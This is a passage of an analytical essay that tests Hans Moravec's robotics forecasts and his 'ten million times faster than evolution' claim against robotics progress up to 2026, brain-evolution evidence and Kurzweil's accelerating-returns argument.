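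In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec described four generations of "universal robots", machines that would run different programs for different chores, much as a personal computer does. He compared each generation's computing power to an animal's. The robots with a lizard's computing power would be as big as people and do almost any simple chore, but only in situations their programmers had foreseen.

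Mouse-like robots would have several ways of doing each step and would learn which worked best. Their software would reward them for finishing quickly and penalise them for hitting or breaking something. In 1991 Moravec gave the example of a robot that keeps banging its elbow while cooking in a cramped kitchen and gradually switches to its other hand.

Monkey-like robots would rehearse tasks in simulation, where a robot might hit its elbow on a cupboard many times before it cooked a real meal. They could also learn by watching. Human-like robots would add a reasoning program that drew conclusions from the simulation. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, imagined telling such a robot that the bath was running. The robot would work out that the bath was going to overflow, and would go to turn off the tap.

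In that 1994 essay he gave each generation a decade. By 1999 he had raised his estimate of each generation's computing power three- to fivefold. He then gave dates only for the lizard-like robots (by 2010) and the human-like ones (by 2040), and both dates agree with the earlier schedule.

| Generation | MIPS in the 1994 version | MIPS in the 1999 version | Decade given in 1994 | How it learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
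| Lizard-like | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2000–2010 | It does not; programmers supply everything |
| Mouse-like | 30,000 | 100,000 | 2010–2020 | Trial and error on the job |
| Monkey-like | 1 million | 5 million | 2020–2030 | Rehearsal in simulation, and imitation |
| Human-like | 30 million | 100 million | 2030–2040 | Reasoning about the simulation |

Moravec expected sales of each kind of robot to pay for the next. Self-navigating industrial vehicles would come first, followed by robot vacuum cleaners for about $1,000, then cleaning robots with arms, and finally universal robots. Reliability would decide whether customers bought them. In the 1980s and 1990s, buyers had rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. They forgave a failure if the robot had first run for six months without trouble.

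### Why physical skills come last

Moravec's timetable reflects a pattern that surprised the first AI researchers. By the 1960s, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as a first-year college student. But when researchers connected computers to cameras and robot arms, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. This pattern, in which machines often do easily what people find hard but often struggle with what a small child does without thinking, is now known as Moravec's paradox.

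His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving well for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become extremely efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it clumsily. Moravec (2000) used arithmetic as an example in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. Early computers seemed powerful only because people are so bad at it. People use tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If those neurons could be rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, a person would outperform the early computers a millionfold.

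In his 1998 paper, Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and computer performance to a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, which began to flood in the 1950s. Chess and theorem proving are the foothills. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the highest peaks, which he expected the flood to cover by about 2048.

AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, so the foothills in Moravec's picture are under water. But the picture shows the order in which computers will match human abilities more clearly than the dates. It puts dexterity above chess without showing how much more computing power dexterity needs.

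### Vacuum cleaners, warehouses and cars

Moravec was right that home cleaning would be the first mass market for robots. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, says one of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. The next step had not followed by mid-2026, when Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture.

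Factories use far more robots than they did in 1999, but mostly for fixed tasks. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots at work in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

Warehouse robots work well because engineers design the building around them. At a warehouse in the Netherlands that ships clothes for Guess, 127 robots fetch goods from 60,000 storage locations and handle 40,000 to 70,000 pieces a day, according to GXO (2026), the logistics company that runs it. The robots bring the goods to eight stations, where people pick out the items.

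Driverless cars come closest to the adaptable machines that Moravec predicted. In 1995 Navlab V, a vehicle from his institute, crossed the United States and drove itself more than 95% of the time, using a 25-MIPS laptop. Thirty years later, Waymo, Google's sister company, was carrying passengers in five major American cities without a driver in the car.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, points out that people still help driverless cars, and argues that the rate of human intervention will decide whether the cars succeed. Customer agents take reports of faults, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

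### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Humanoid robots are the nearest thing to Moravec's universal robots, because their makers want one machine to do many jobs in places built for people. Companies now sell them in the tens of thousands, though the counts differ:

- City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* cites the research firm IDC, which counted nearly 25,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026.
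- Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives a slightly lower figure.
- Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry committee that counted over 40,000 from China alone.

Shipment figures are a poor measure of how many humanoid robots are working. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, who estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. Customers bought most of the others for entertainment. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) reports that the factory robots are mostly in test projects.

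The best-documented projects each involve one narrow task. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a robot from the company Figure placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that about a dozen humanoids at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings loaded more than 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours and succeeded over 98% of the time. Each cycle takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

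Agility Robotics (2026) says its Digit robots have moved more than 100,000 storage bins at a GXO warehouse in Georgia since June 2024. That is about 120 a day for the whole site. According to Nexithon Technologies, Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its robots, but no company publishes how many bins a humanoid moves in an hour, how often it is available for work or what share of its tasks needs a person. A buyer would need those figures. GXO's chief executive said the company had not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years.

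Homes are harder for robots. In September 2026 Figure tested its robots in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and they completed the whole chore in 56% of trials. Another company, 1X, takes orders for a $20,000 home robot. Owners can schedule a remote human expert to supervise tasks the robot cannot handle alone.

Robots are slow even at a simple task with a fixed arm. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four publicly available AI models on moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. He counted failed attempts as slow ones. The two best models averaged about 77 seconds per item, while a person operating the same arm by remote control averaged 10.5 seconds.

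Those models predate a burst of progress in the autumn of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) uses five benchmarks to track the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. The top two systems are now general language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

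Moravec expected robots to perceive, learn and rehearse first and to acquire human-like reasoning last. Companies are instead connecting programs that reason very well to machines that still lack the dependable physical skills he wanted from the lizard-like generation.

Robots still have trouble using their hands. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse. None put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts with a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. Whenever the robot shelved a box, it pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it.

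### Moravec's test

By one measure, robots can now carry more computing power than Moravec thought was needed to match a human brain. Nvidia advertises its Jetson Thor, a computer designed to go inside robots, at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 4-bit precision, or 20 times his estimate. At 32 bits it does roughly 8 × 10^12, or 8 million MIPS, which is more than the 5 million he assigned to monkey-like robots but less than a tenth of his estimate for the human brain. Robots can also use computers elsewhere, as when a language model in a data centre controls them.

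Such robots still haven't mastered several skills, including loading a washing machine and getting around an ordinary home. By Moravec's own test, these failures count against his assumption that ability follows computing power. Brooks adds that nobody has a robot that can repeatedly help an elderly person get out of bed, wash or use the toilet.

It is too early to judge Moravec's prediction for human skills. Robots have had computers of this power only since about 2025, and Moravec observed that commercial robots usually lag about a decade behind laboratory ones. Whether these computers are powerful enough also depends on the precision needed and on whether his estimate of the brain's computing power is right.

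A single chip came close to the 100,000 MIPS of Moravec's mouse-like robots in 2008, but robots still cannot run through a cluttered house as a mouse does. Something besides computing power has therefore been missing for nearly two decades, which contradicts his expectation that robots' skills would keep pace with their computers. The missing part could be data, better hands or better software, so this does not show that brains have an ability that computers can never have.

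### Four explanations for the gap

**Robots have too little training data.** Language models learned from an enormous amount of text, but there is no comparable record of physical work. City News Service reports that a general robot model would need tens of millions of hours of robots interacting with real objects, and that about 500,000 hours are available. Figure's home trials are the best evidence that data matters. A model trained with the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 56% of the chores, while one trained without it, under otherwise identical conditions, completed 9%.

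Rehearsal in simulation, as Moravec proposed, helps only up to a point. At the bearing factory, simulated data brought a robot's score to between 30 and 60, and data from training grounds brought it to about 80. Success rates passed 98% only after the robots had learned on the production line, with its oil stains and changing light.

**Poor hands and little sense of touch.** In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks writes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it. After researchers anaesthetised her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. He adds that robot hands with jointed fingers are still too weak and wear out too quickly for industrial work, so most robots use two parallel fingers or a suction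 cup.

A lack of touch explains only part of the gap between robots and people. The woman who lost the feeling in her fingertips could still light the match, though slowly. In Arkhangelskiy's experiment, the person and the AI models used the same arm and two-fingered gripper, and the person was seven times faster, so that part of the gap comes from the control software. But moving objects between bins allows for small errors, and the result may not hold for threading a cable or fastening a button.

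**The demand for reliability.** The bearing robots load about 60 parts an hour, so a 98% success rate allows a failure every 50 minutes. Moravec's customers wanted only one mistake in six months. A robot working 40 hours a week would load about 62,000 parts in that time, so it would need a success rate of about 99.998%. The real requirement is looser because some failures are harmless, such as a dropped part that the robot picks up again. Still, the last two percentage points may take more work than the first 98, because each remaining kind of failure is rarer and provides fewer examples to learn from.

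**The estimate of the brain's computing power may be too low.** If matching the brain takes 10^17 operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, then even Jetson Thor's 4-bit rating is 50 times too small. Moravec's paradox makes this explanation more plausible for physical skills than for reasoning, because evolution devoted so much of the brain to seeing and moving. It also fits the recent lead of large language models over smaller robot models, though the larger models have more general knowledge as well as more computing power.

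Other evidence suggests that computing power is not the main limit on today's robots. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a control model that issues commands 32 times a second on one consumer graphics card, uses less than a gigabyte of its memory, and succeeded in 97.6% of 2,000 simulated trials. In another experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to make robot arms stand three bottles upright. With the same AI model, better control software cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4 and raised successes from five out of ten to ten out of ten, so a lack of computing power cannot explain the difference.

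### Will scaling be enough?

Optimists expect larger models and more data to give robots general skill, as they did for language models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) argues that a general model already captures enough about the physical world to learn new tasks, or control a new robot, from much less data. Koetsier's *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (2026) reports that Figure is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told City News Service that his biggest mistake of the past decade was "not believing in AI enough".

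The optimists' strongest numbers come from Playground. If progress since September continued, the best system would within a year complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark for real robots, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. That projection extrapolates a year ahead from three months of data, and it doesn't cover reliability over months of work.

Brooks calls the idea that humanoids will soon replace human workers "pure fantasy thinking", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that he thinks investors are wasting their money. He accepts that learning from large datasets transformed speech recognition, image recognition and language, but argues that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech systems, for example, built on decades of telephone research into which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable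 way to record, store or replay touch, and a video of someone's hands doesn't capture the forces involved.

Folding towels needs little touch, so Figure's results do not settle the argument. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that a robot can fold a towel by opening and closing its hand, with a precision of one to three centimetres. Playground's results on precision tasks challenge Brooks more seriously. The best systems made no measurable progress on these tasks in the year to August 2026, but then the leader's odds of success, measured against a reference model, rose 21-fold in three months. Brooks made his argument before this rise.

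Both sides have commercial interests. Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and most of the optimists make humanoids or the models that control them. Brooks's forecasts are specific enough to check. He expects no generally available dexterous robot hands before 2030, hopes for them by 2040, and thinks the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. A humanoid that paid for itself within that time by assembling wiring or fastening clothes would refute the last forecast, but GXO's expected return within a couple of years would not if its robots only carry bins.

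## The claim that robots evolve ten million times faster than animals did

Moravec based separate estimates of ten million on the size of computer memories, the weight of brains and the behaviour of robots. The evidence is much better for some of these estimates than for others.

### Neurons and bits

Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (December 2000) compares the number of neurons in the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian period, when most of the main groups of animals appeared, with the number of bits of memory in common large computers since the 1940s. The table pairs each group of animals with the computers whose memory came closest. The last column gives the time evolution took to advance from the previous row, divided by the time engineers took.

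| Animals | Neurons | Appeared | Computers with a similar number of bits | Speed-up since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals | A few hundred | Over 570 million years ago | 1940 | |
| Primitive fish | 100,000 | 470 million years ago | 1955 | 7 million |
| Amphibians | A few million | 370 million years ago | 1965 | 10 million |
| Small mammals | Several hundred million | 220 million years ago | 1985 | 7.5 million |
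| Early primates | Up to several billion | Soon after 65 million years ago | 1995 | About 15 million |
| Apes | 20 billion | 30 million years ago | 2000 | About 7 million |
| Humans | 100 billion | Now | 2005 (forecast) | 6 million |

Between the primitive fish and humans, the number of neurons rose a millionfold, from 10^5 to 10^11. Moravec expected computer memory to make the same climb between 1955 and 2005:

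- Doublings: log2(10^11 ÷ 10^5) = 19.9.
- Nervous systems: 470 million years ÷ 19.9 = one doubling every 23.6 million years.
- Computer memory: 50 years ÷ 19.9 = one doubling every 2.5 years.
- Speed-up: 470 million ÷ 50 = 9.4 million.

According to Moravec, computers gained about as much capacity in a decade as large nervous systems gained in a hundred million years.

He admitted that matching one neuron with one bit is arbitrary, but the choice hardly affects the estimated speed. If one neuron matched a thousand bits, computers would reach each animal's level about 25 years later, but they would still take 50 years to go from fish level to human level.

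The neuron counts are rougher than the computer figures. Brains rarely fossilise, so Moravec used living animals such as hagfish and salamanders to stand in for extinct ones. His entry for apes is probably much too high. *Aegyptopithecus*, a primate that lived about 30 million years ago, had a brain of less than 30 cubic centimetres, while a chimpanzee's is about 400. Correcting that entry would not change the overall speed-up, which is calculated from only the first and last entries in the series.

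Moravec also switched animals partway through his table, following our own ancestors from the mammals onwards and leaving out the bigger brains around them. By his own account, the dinosaurs that lived alongside the first mammals had several billion neurons, about ten times as many as the mammals. If the largest nervous system of 220 million years ago had 5 billion neurons, the largest size doubled about every 16 million years before that date and only every 51 million years afterwards. The table shows a smooth climb because of the switch.

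### When computers reached 100 billion bits

Moravec expected a memory of 10^11 bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, to be standard by 2005, but a typical new personal computer that year had a gigabyte or less. His own laboratory used a mainframe with 500 kilobytes in 1980 and a Macintosh with 500 megabytes in 2000, a doubling every two years. At that pace, 12.5 gigabytes would not arrive until 2009. In ordinary desktop computers, 16 gigabytes, the first common size above his threshold, became usual only around 2018.

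The forecast looks better if it refers to disks. Moravec's figure for 1955 was for rotating magnetic memory, the predecessor of the hard disk, and ordinary personal computers had 12.5-gigabyte disks by about 2000.

| What reaches 10^11 bits | Year | Years since 1955 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks in personal computers | About 2000 | 45 | 10.4 million |
| Memory, as Moravec expected | 2005 | 50 | 9.4 million |
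| Memory, on his laboratory's trend | 2009 | 54 | 8.7 million |
| Memory in ordinary desktop computers | About 2018 | 63 | 7.5 million |

The 13-year error in the date lowers the speed-up by only a fifth, and using the largest computers raises it. Roadrunner, a 2008 supercomputer, had 98 terabytes of memory, about 8 × 10^14 bits. Memory had doubled 33 times from 10^5 bits in 1955, or once every 1.6 years, which makes the speed-up about 15 million. The largest computers are arguably the fairer match, since Moravec was comparing the largest nervous systems.

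### Brains that double every fifteen million years

Moravec (2000) gave a different rate for animals in *Robots*, the slides for a talk two months before the article. He estimated that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every fifteen million years since the start of the Cambrian, which he put at 550 million years ago. The processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two, which is 7.5 to 15 million times as fast.

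The fifteen-million-year doubling time is based on weight, not neuron counts. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, July 2000) describes the largest nervous systems growing from fractions of a microgram to several kilograms. If the endpoints are a tenth of a microgram and five kilograms, the increase is 50-billion-fold, or 35.5 doublings. Over 550 million years, that is one doubling every 15.5 million years.

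Brain weight grows faster than the number of neurons, partly because larger brains tend to have larger neurons and more wiring between them. The five-kilogram figure is also not the weight of a human brain. As Moravec noted in his 1978 essay, elephants have brains about five times the size of a human's, and sperm whales have the largest of all. Brain weight is therefore a doubtful guide to intelligence, even among mammals.

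Robin Hanson estimated a slower rate for animals. His 2000 paper on long-term economic growth treats the growth of animal brains as the first stage of a history that continues through hunting, farming and industry, and gives that stage a doubling time of about 34 million years. The next table shows each estimate for animals divided by the doubling times for computing power that Moravec gave for successive decades, and by the 30 months that Epoch AI found for graphics processors between 2006 and 2021.

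| Period | Computing power doubles every | Speed-up if brains double every 15 million years (weight) | Every 23.6 million years (neurons) | Every 34 million years (Hanson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s–1970s | 24 months | 7.5 million | 12 million | 17 million |
| 1980s | 18 months | 10 million | 16 million | 23 million |
| 1990s | 12 months | 15 million | 24 million | 34 million |
| 2006–2021 | 30 months | 6 million | 9 million | 14 million |

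All twelve results lie between 6 and 34 million, so "about ten million" is a fair summary of the average rates. But the speed-up more than halved after the mid-2000s, when prices started to fall more slowly.

### Other ways to measure a brain

Moravec estimated a brain's processing speed by assigning about 50,000 MIPS to every gram of nervous tissue, so his speed estimates grow exactly as fast as brain weight and add no new information.

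Counting synapses instead of neurons mostly changes the date when computers match the human brain. In the 1998 exchange about Moravec's paper, Anders Sandberg agreed that one byte per synapse fits experience with neural models, which gives a human brain about 10^14 bytes. That is roughly 8,000 times as many bits as Moravec used in his comparison with computer memory, or 13 more doublings. At 2.5 years per doubling, an ordinary computer would reach the human level in about 2037 instead of 2005. The speed-up changes only if the number of synapses per neuron also grew during evolution. If it grew tenfold after the first fish, total synapses doubled every 20 million years, and the speed-up falls from 9.4 million to about 8 million.

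Brain size relative to body size grew much more slowly. A typical mammal's brain is about ten times as large as that of a reptile of the same weight, and a human's is about seven times what one would expect for a mammal of our weight. Together that is a 70-fold increase, or about six doublings. Over 470 million years, that is one doubling every 77 million years, so by this measure robots evolve about 30 million times faster. But a computer has no body to control, so the measure has no equivalent for computers.

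Fossils also show that the pace varied widely. Our ancestors of about three million years ago, such as *Australopithecus*, had brains of around 450 cubic centimetres. Ours are about three times as large, so brain size in the human line doubled roughly every 1.9 million years. Computing power that doubles every two years is doubling about one million times faster, a tenth of Moravec's figure.

Brains sometimes became smaller relative to bodies. In 2022 the palaeontologist Ornella Bertrand and colleagues scanned the skulls of mammals that lived in the ten million years after the dinosaurs died out, and found that their bodies had grown faster than their brains. Larger relative brains evolved later, in several groups independently. Moravec had cited those first ten million years as a burst of innovation after a disaster, which was true of the variety and size of mammals but not of their relative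 brain size.

### Freitas's estimate from 1979

Freitas (1979) arrived at a figure of this size before Moravec. While speculating about machine life on other planets in *Xenology*, he guessed that, compared with living things, machines that people design evolve 10^4 to 10^5 times faster and machines that help to design their successors evolve 10^6 to 10^7 times faster.

He got the lower figure from two examples outside computing. In about 1,000 years, the power available to humans rose from that of bare muscle to that of moon rockets and giant earthmovers, an increase of four to six orders of magnitude. Evolution took 10 to 100 million years to achieve a comparable increase with the giant dinosaurs. Breeders took 300 years to produce a tiny horse resembling one of its ancestors from 30 million years ago, so the change was 100,000 times faster than the original one.

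Freitas based the higher figure on memory, as Moravec did later. Within the last century, the total memory of the world's computers had grown roughly ten billion times, from a few thousand bits to about 10^13. Animal brains had taken about a billion years to grow by a similar factor. A billion years divided by a hundred years is ten million.

This calculation is weaker than Moravec's. Electronic computers were only about 35 years old in 1979, so the same numbers give nearly 30 million. More seriously, Freitas compared all the computers on Earth with a single brain, so part of the growth he measured came from building more machines. He also presented the result as the speed at which machines improve themselves, although people had designed the computers in his data with limited help from other computers.

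His examples are still useful because they show how much the answer depends on the trait. Engines and horses changed about 100,000 times faster than animals had, while computer memory grew about ten million times faster. A robot needs strong, dexterous hands as well as memory, and neither man's calculation is evidence that hands improve as fast as memory chips.

### From computer memory to robot intelligence

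The strongest version of Moravec's claim is about what robots can do. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) applies the factor of ten million to "robot intelligence" in its main figure and derives it from behaviour in the text. Animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and animals with brains as capable as a guppy's appeared perhaps 200 million years later. Self-contained robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, robots would repeat the remaining 350 million years of evolution in 35 years and be as intelligent as humans by about 2038.

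The weak point is how Moravec decided that a robot was as capable as a guppy. His list of milestones starts with the "tortoises" that the brain researcher William Grey Walter built around 1950, which steered towards a lighted hutch to recharge. Moravec compared these to bacteria, called the Stanford Cart of 1980 "sluglike", and put robots that mapped rooms in three dimensions in 2000 at guppy level. The early comparisons are at least based on behaviour, but the scale in his figure places machines by their MIPS, using his estimate from the retina. A robot with a 1,000-MIPS computer therefore counts as a guppy whether or not it can find food, avoid predators or school with other fish. The speed-up in "intelligence" is then largely a speed-up in hardware.

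The 20-year figure is also generous. In the list from 2000, Moravec compared the first computer-controlled robots, built around 1970, to the first animals with nervous systems. Robots reached guppy level 30 years later, which means they evolved 7 million times faster than animals did. At that rate, they would take 52 years to cover the remaining 350 million years of animal evolution, and would reach human level around 2050 instead of 2038.

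At ten million times the speed of evolution, the 23 years since Moravec's 2003 calculation should have advanced robots by 230 million years, to the level of animals that lived about 120 million years ago, which included small mammals. Robots in 2026 can't move through a cluttered house as well as a mouse can, yet the language models that control some of them can prove theorems. Robots have acquired abilities in an order that no animal lineage followed, so they no longer match a single point on an evolutionary timeline. Moravec called the parallel "loose" in his 1991 essay, which fits the evidence better than a precise multiple.

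Moravec also doubted that the speed-up would be constant. In Bertocchini's *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he said that the steps from lizard to mouse to monkey to human each took evolution about half as long as the one before, while his timetable gave robots ten years for every step. With a constant speed-up, the three steps would take 10, 5 and 2.5 years, so human-like robots would follow lizard-like ones in 17.5 years instead of 30. Since he expected lizard-like robots in 2010, human-like ones would arrive in about 2027. He kept the slower schedule but said that vigorous young developers might beat it.

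### Design and natural selection

*Ripples and Puddles* attributes the faster improvement of computers than brains to human foresight and culture, which allow bigger steps than blind evolution. Moravec's 1978 essay contains a more exact argument, and neither explanation depends on intelligence being easy to build. The essay argues that the time needed to find the best arrangement of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts, unless the designer builds in stages. Suppose a device has 30 parts, each with two possible forms. Testing every combination takes 2^30, or about a billion, trials. Designing three modules of ten parts one at a time takes 3 × 2^10, or about 3,000. The result may be less efficient than the best possible device, but it is finished sooner.

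Evolution also builds in stages, from proteins to cells to organs, as Moravec pointed out, so this can't be the whole difference. Engineers can also combine inventions from unrelated products, as when a phone maker buys a camera chip from another company, whereas a bat can't take a feature from a bird. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom Freitas quotes, thought this could make designed evolution a million times faster, because nature has to wait for a lucky recombination of genes.

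The effort behind computers was also not steady. Spending on chips rose for years, so some of the growth in memory came from larger budgets. Moravec told Hanson that information technology had moved at ten million times the speed of evolution because hundreds of thousands of people had made frequent small contributions and occasional large ones. In his 2000 article, he argued that evolution ran its experiments at a roughly steady rate, and that a steady engineering effort should likewise produce exponential growth in robots.

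The two series also measure different kinds of progress. Buyers want more memory in almost every computer, so the whole market moves upward. Natural selection favours a bigger brain only where the benefits outweigh the energy it uses, and most animals get by with a small one. Freitas's *Xenology* points out that invertebrate nervous systems have hardly improved in hundreds of millions of years, although invertebrates are by far the most numerous animals. Moravec recognised this. He described the simple end of the range as crowded with competitors and the complex end as open, so that now and then a slightly more complex animal succeeds and raises the record. The growth of the largest brain therefore measures how fast a record rises as life diversifies, not how fast evolution could produce intelligence if selection consistently favoured it. The growth of human brains over three million years,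 at roughly ten times the average rate, is better evidence on that question.

### Kurzweil's law as a theory of evolution

Kurzweil went further than Moravec and argued that biology and technology are one process that keeps getting faster. He explained the falling cost of computing as the result of feedback, in which each stage produces better methods that the next stage uses. His law of accelerating returns, set out in the 2001 essay, extends this feedback to all of evolution. He treats technology as the continuation of biological evolution by a species that can keep records and build on them.

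His evidence is a series of milestones with shrinking intervals:

| Development | Time it took, according to Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Primitive cells | Billions of years |
| Major changes during the Cambrian explosion | Tens of millions of years |
| Humanoids | Millions of years |
| *Homo sapiens* | Hundreds of thousands of years |
| Sharp edges, fire and the wheel | Tens of thousands of years |
| A major change in technology around the year 1000 | A century or two |
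| A major change in technology in 2001 | A few years |

Some of the early acceleration is real, and the feedback has a plausible basis. Moravec's 1978 essay lists inventions that sped up evolution, including DNA, sexual reproduction and the ability of mammals to learn much of their behaviour after birth. Human culture sped things up again, because people can pass on what they learn without waiting for genes to change.

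The list is poor evidence for a law, however, because the intervals depend on which events Kurzweil chose. If someone picks one important event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to the last decade, each gap will be a tenth of the one before, whatever the events are. People naturally choose this way because they know far more about recent history and count its inventions as separate milestones, while they group a hundred million years of ancient life under one heading. The biologist PZ Myers raised this objection to a Kurzweil chart of such milestones.

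The events are also of different kinds. The origin of cells changed all later life, while the World Wide Web, Kurzweil's example of a recent change, is one product of one species. A list that counted biological changes on the same scale as the Web would include thousands of new organs and ways of living. Some of the dates are wrong too. Sharp stone tools are more than two million years older than our species and the wheel is only about 5,500 years old, so people didn't develop sharp edges, fire and the wheel over tens of thousands of years.

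Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the 21st century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. If the rate doubles at the start of each decade, including the first, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If it rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800. Either way, the estimate needs a unit of progress, and Kurzweil gives none that would let someone compare 1900 with 2000, or either with the Cambrian.

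Kurzweil's evidence on computing is much better than his evidence on biological milestones, because people can measure calculations per second for 1,000 dollars. But the computing curve does not depend on those milestones. Computers could improve exponentially even if evolution had never accelerated. On Moravec's figures, the largest brains doubled at a steady rate, without the acceleration Kurzweil describes.

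### Culture and biology on one scale

Two studies avoided the problem of choosing milestones by measuring ordinary traits, such as the size of an object or an animal, and calculating how fast those traits change.

In 2012 the archaeologist Charles Perreault compared changes in human technologies in the archaeological record with changes in the bodies of animals. He found that measured rates depend strongly on the length of time they cover. They are lower over long periods because a trait that changes quickly in one direction for a while may later reverse or stand still. This pattern was already known in animals, and Perreault found it in artefacts too. After correcting for it, he still found that culture changes faster than biology, even when he accounted for differences in how fast species reproduce.

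Moravec's comparison has no such correction. He compares an average over 470 million years, including extinctions and pauses, with an average over 50 years of uninterrupted growth. The correction can't remove the whole gap, since no animal lineage has ever doubled its number of neurons twenty times in anything like 50 years. But it does mean that short bursts in the fossil record, such as the one that produced our own brains, are a fairer comparison than the long average.

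In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues found that pop songs, novels, medical articles and cars had changed over recent decades at rates similar to those of many populations of living animals, although most people assume that modern culture changes very quickly. Their statistical analysis suggested that this is because something, probably people's preferences, keeps pulling many cultural traits back towards a typical value or steers them slowly in one direction.

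The result shows that human design alone doesn't make things evolve ten million times faster than animals. It doesn't contradict Moravec's figures for computer memory, because cars and pop songs have limits that memory chips don't. A car has to fit on the road, and a pop song has to hold a listener's attention. The faster rate is found in electronics, where the industry spent decades making one component smaller, and robots share it only in their computers. Their arms, motors and batteries are closer to cars, and no one has yet measured how quickly robots' skills improve on a scale that also applies to animals.

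## What natural evolution shows about how hard intelligence is to build

Even if computers have grown ten million times faster than nervous systems did, engineers could still fail to find a design that makes them intelligent. Moravec had another argument from evolution for expecting them to succeed:

1. Blind variation and selection produced human intelligence.
2. The process did not need extraordinary luck. It moved in small steps, and each step was an animal that could survive.
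3. Engineers can search for designs at least as well as natural selection can, and they can also copy its results.
4. Engineers can therefore build machines as intelligent as people.

In his 1978 essay, Moravec compared building intelligent machines to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. In a 2000 article on re-evolving the mind, he added that engineers don't need a grand theory of intelligence. He reasoned that if evolution reached intelligence through a chain of viable animals, engineers can reach it through a chain of useful robots, with the history of vertebrate brains as a guide.

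*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes two ways people use the argument from evolution. Some take evolution's success as a sign that good designs are easy to find by one method or another. Others propose to rerun evolution on a computer, which takes no insight into intelligence but a great deal of computing power. Both versions assume that evolution was not extraordinarily lucky. The first, which relies on engineers' ingenuity, also needs evidence that engineers are ingenious enough, and evolution's success doesn't provide it.

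### Moravec's count of experiments

In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec wrote that evolution had produced intelligence after "no more than about 10^18" survival experiments, counting the failed ones. Each experiment is the life of one animal, which either leaves offspring or doesn't. He concluded that a feasible amount of trial and error would also be enough for engineers to build intelligence, since they had already made much of the same progress.

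He gave no calculation for the figure of 10^18 lives. It is plausible if it covers only the species on our own line of descent. Spread over the 550 million years since animals with nervous systems appeared, it comes to about two billion lives a year, which is high for apes and probably low for tiny wormlike ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that 10^19 insects are alive today, so the figure can't include every animal that has ever lived.

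The number 10^18 is small compared with all the life on Earth but large compared with what engineers can test. A million computers, each testing one design per second, would take about 32,000 years to run that many tests. The argument therefore depends on engineers needing far fewer trials than evolution did.

### Octopuses, birds and elephants

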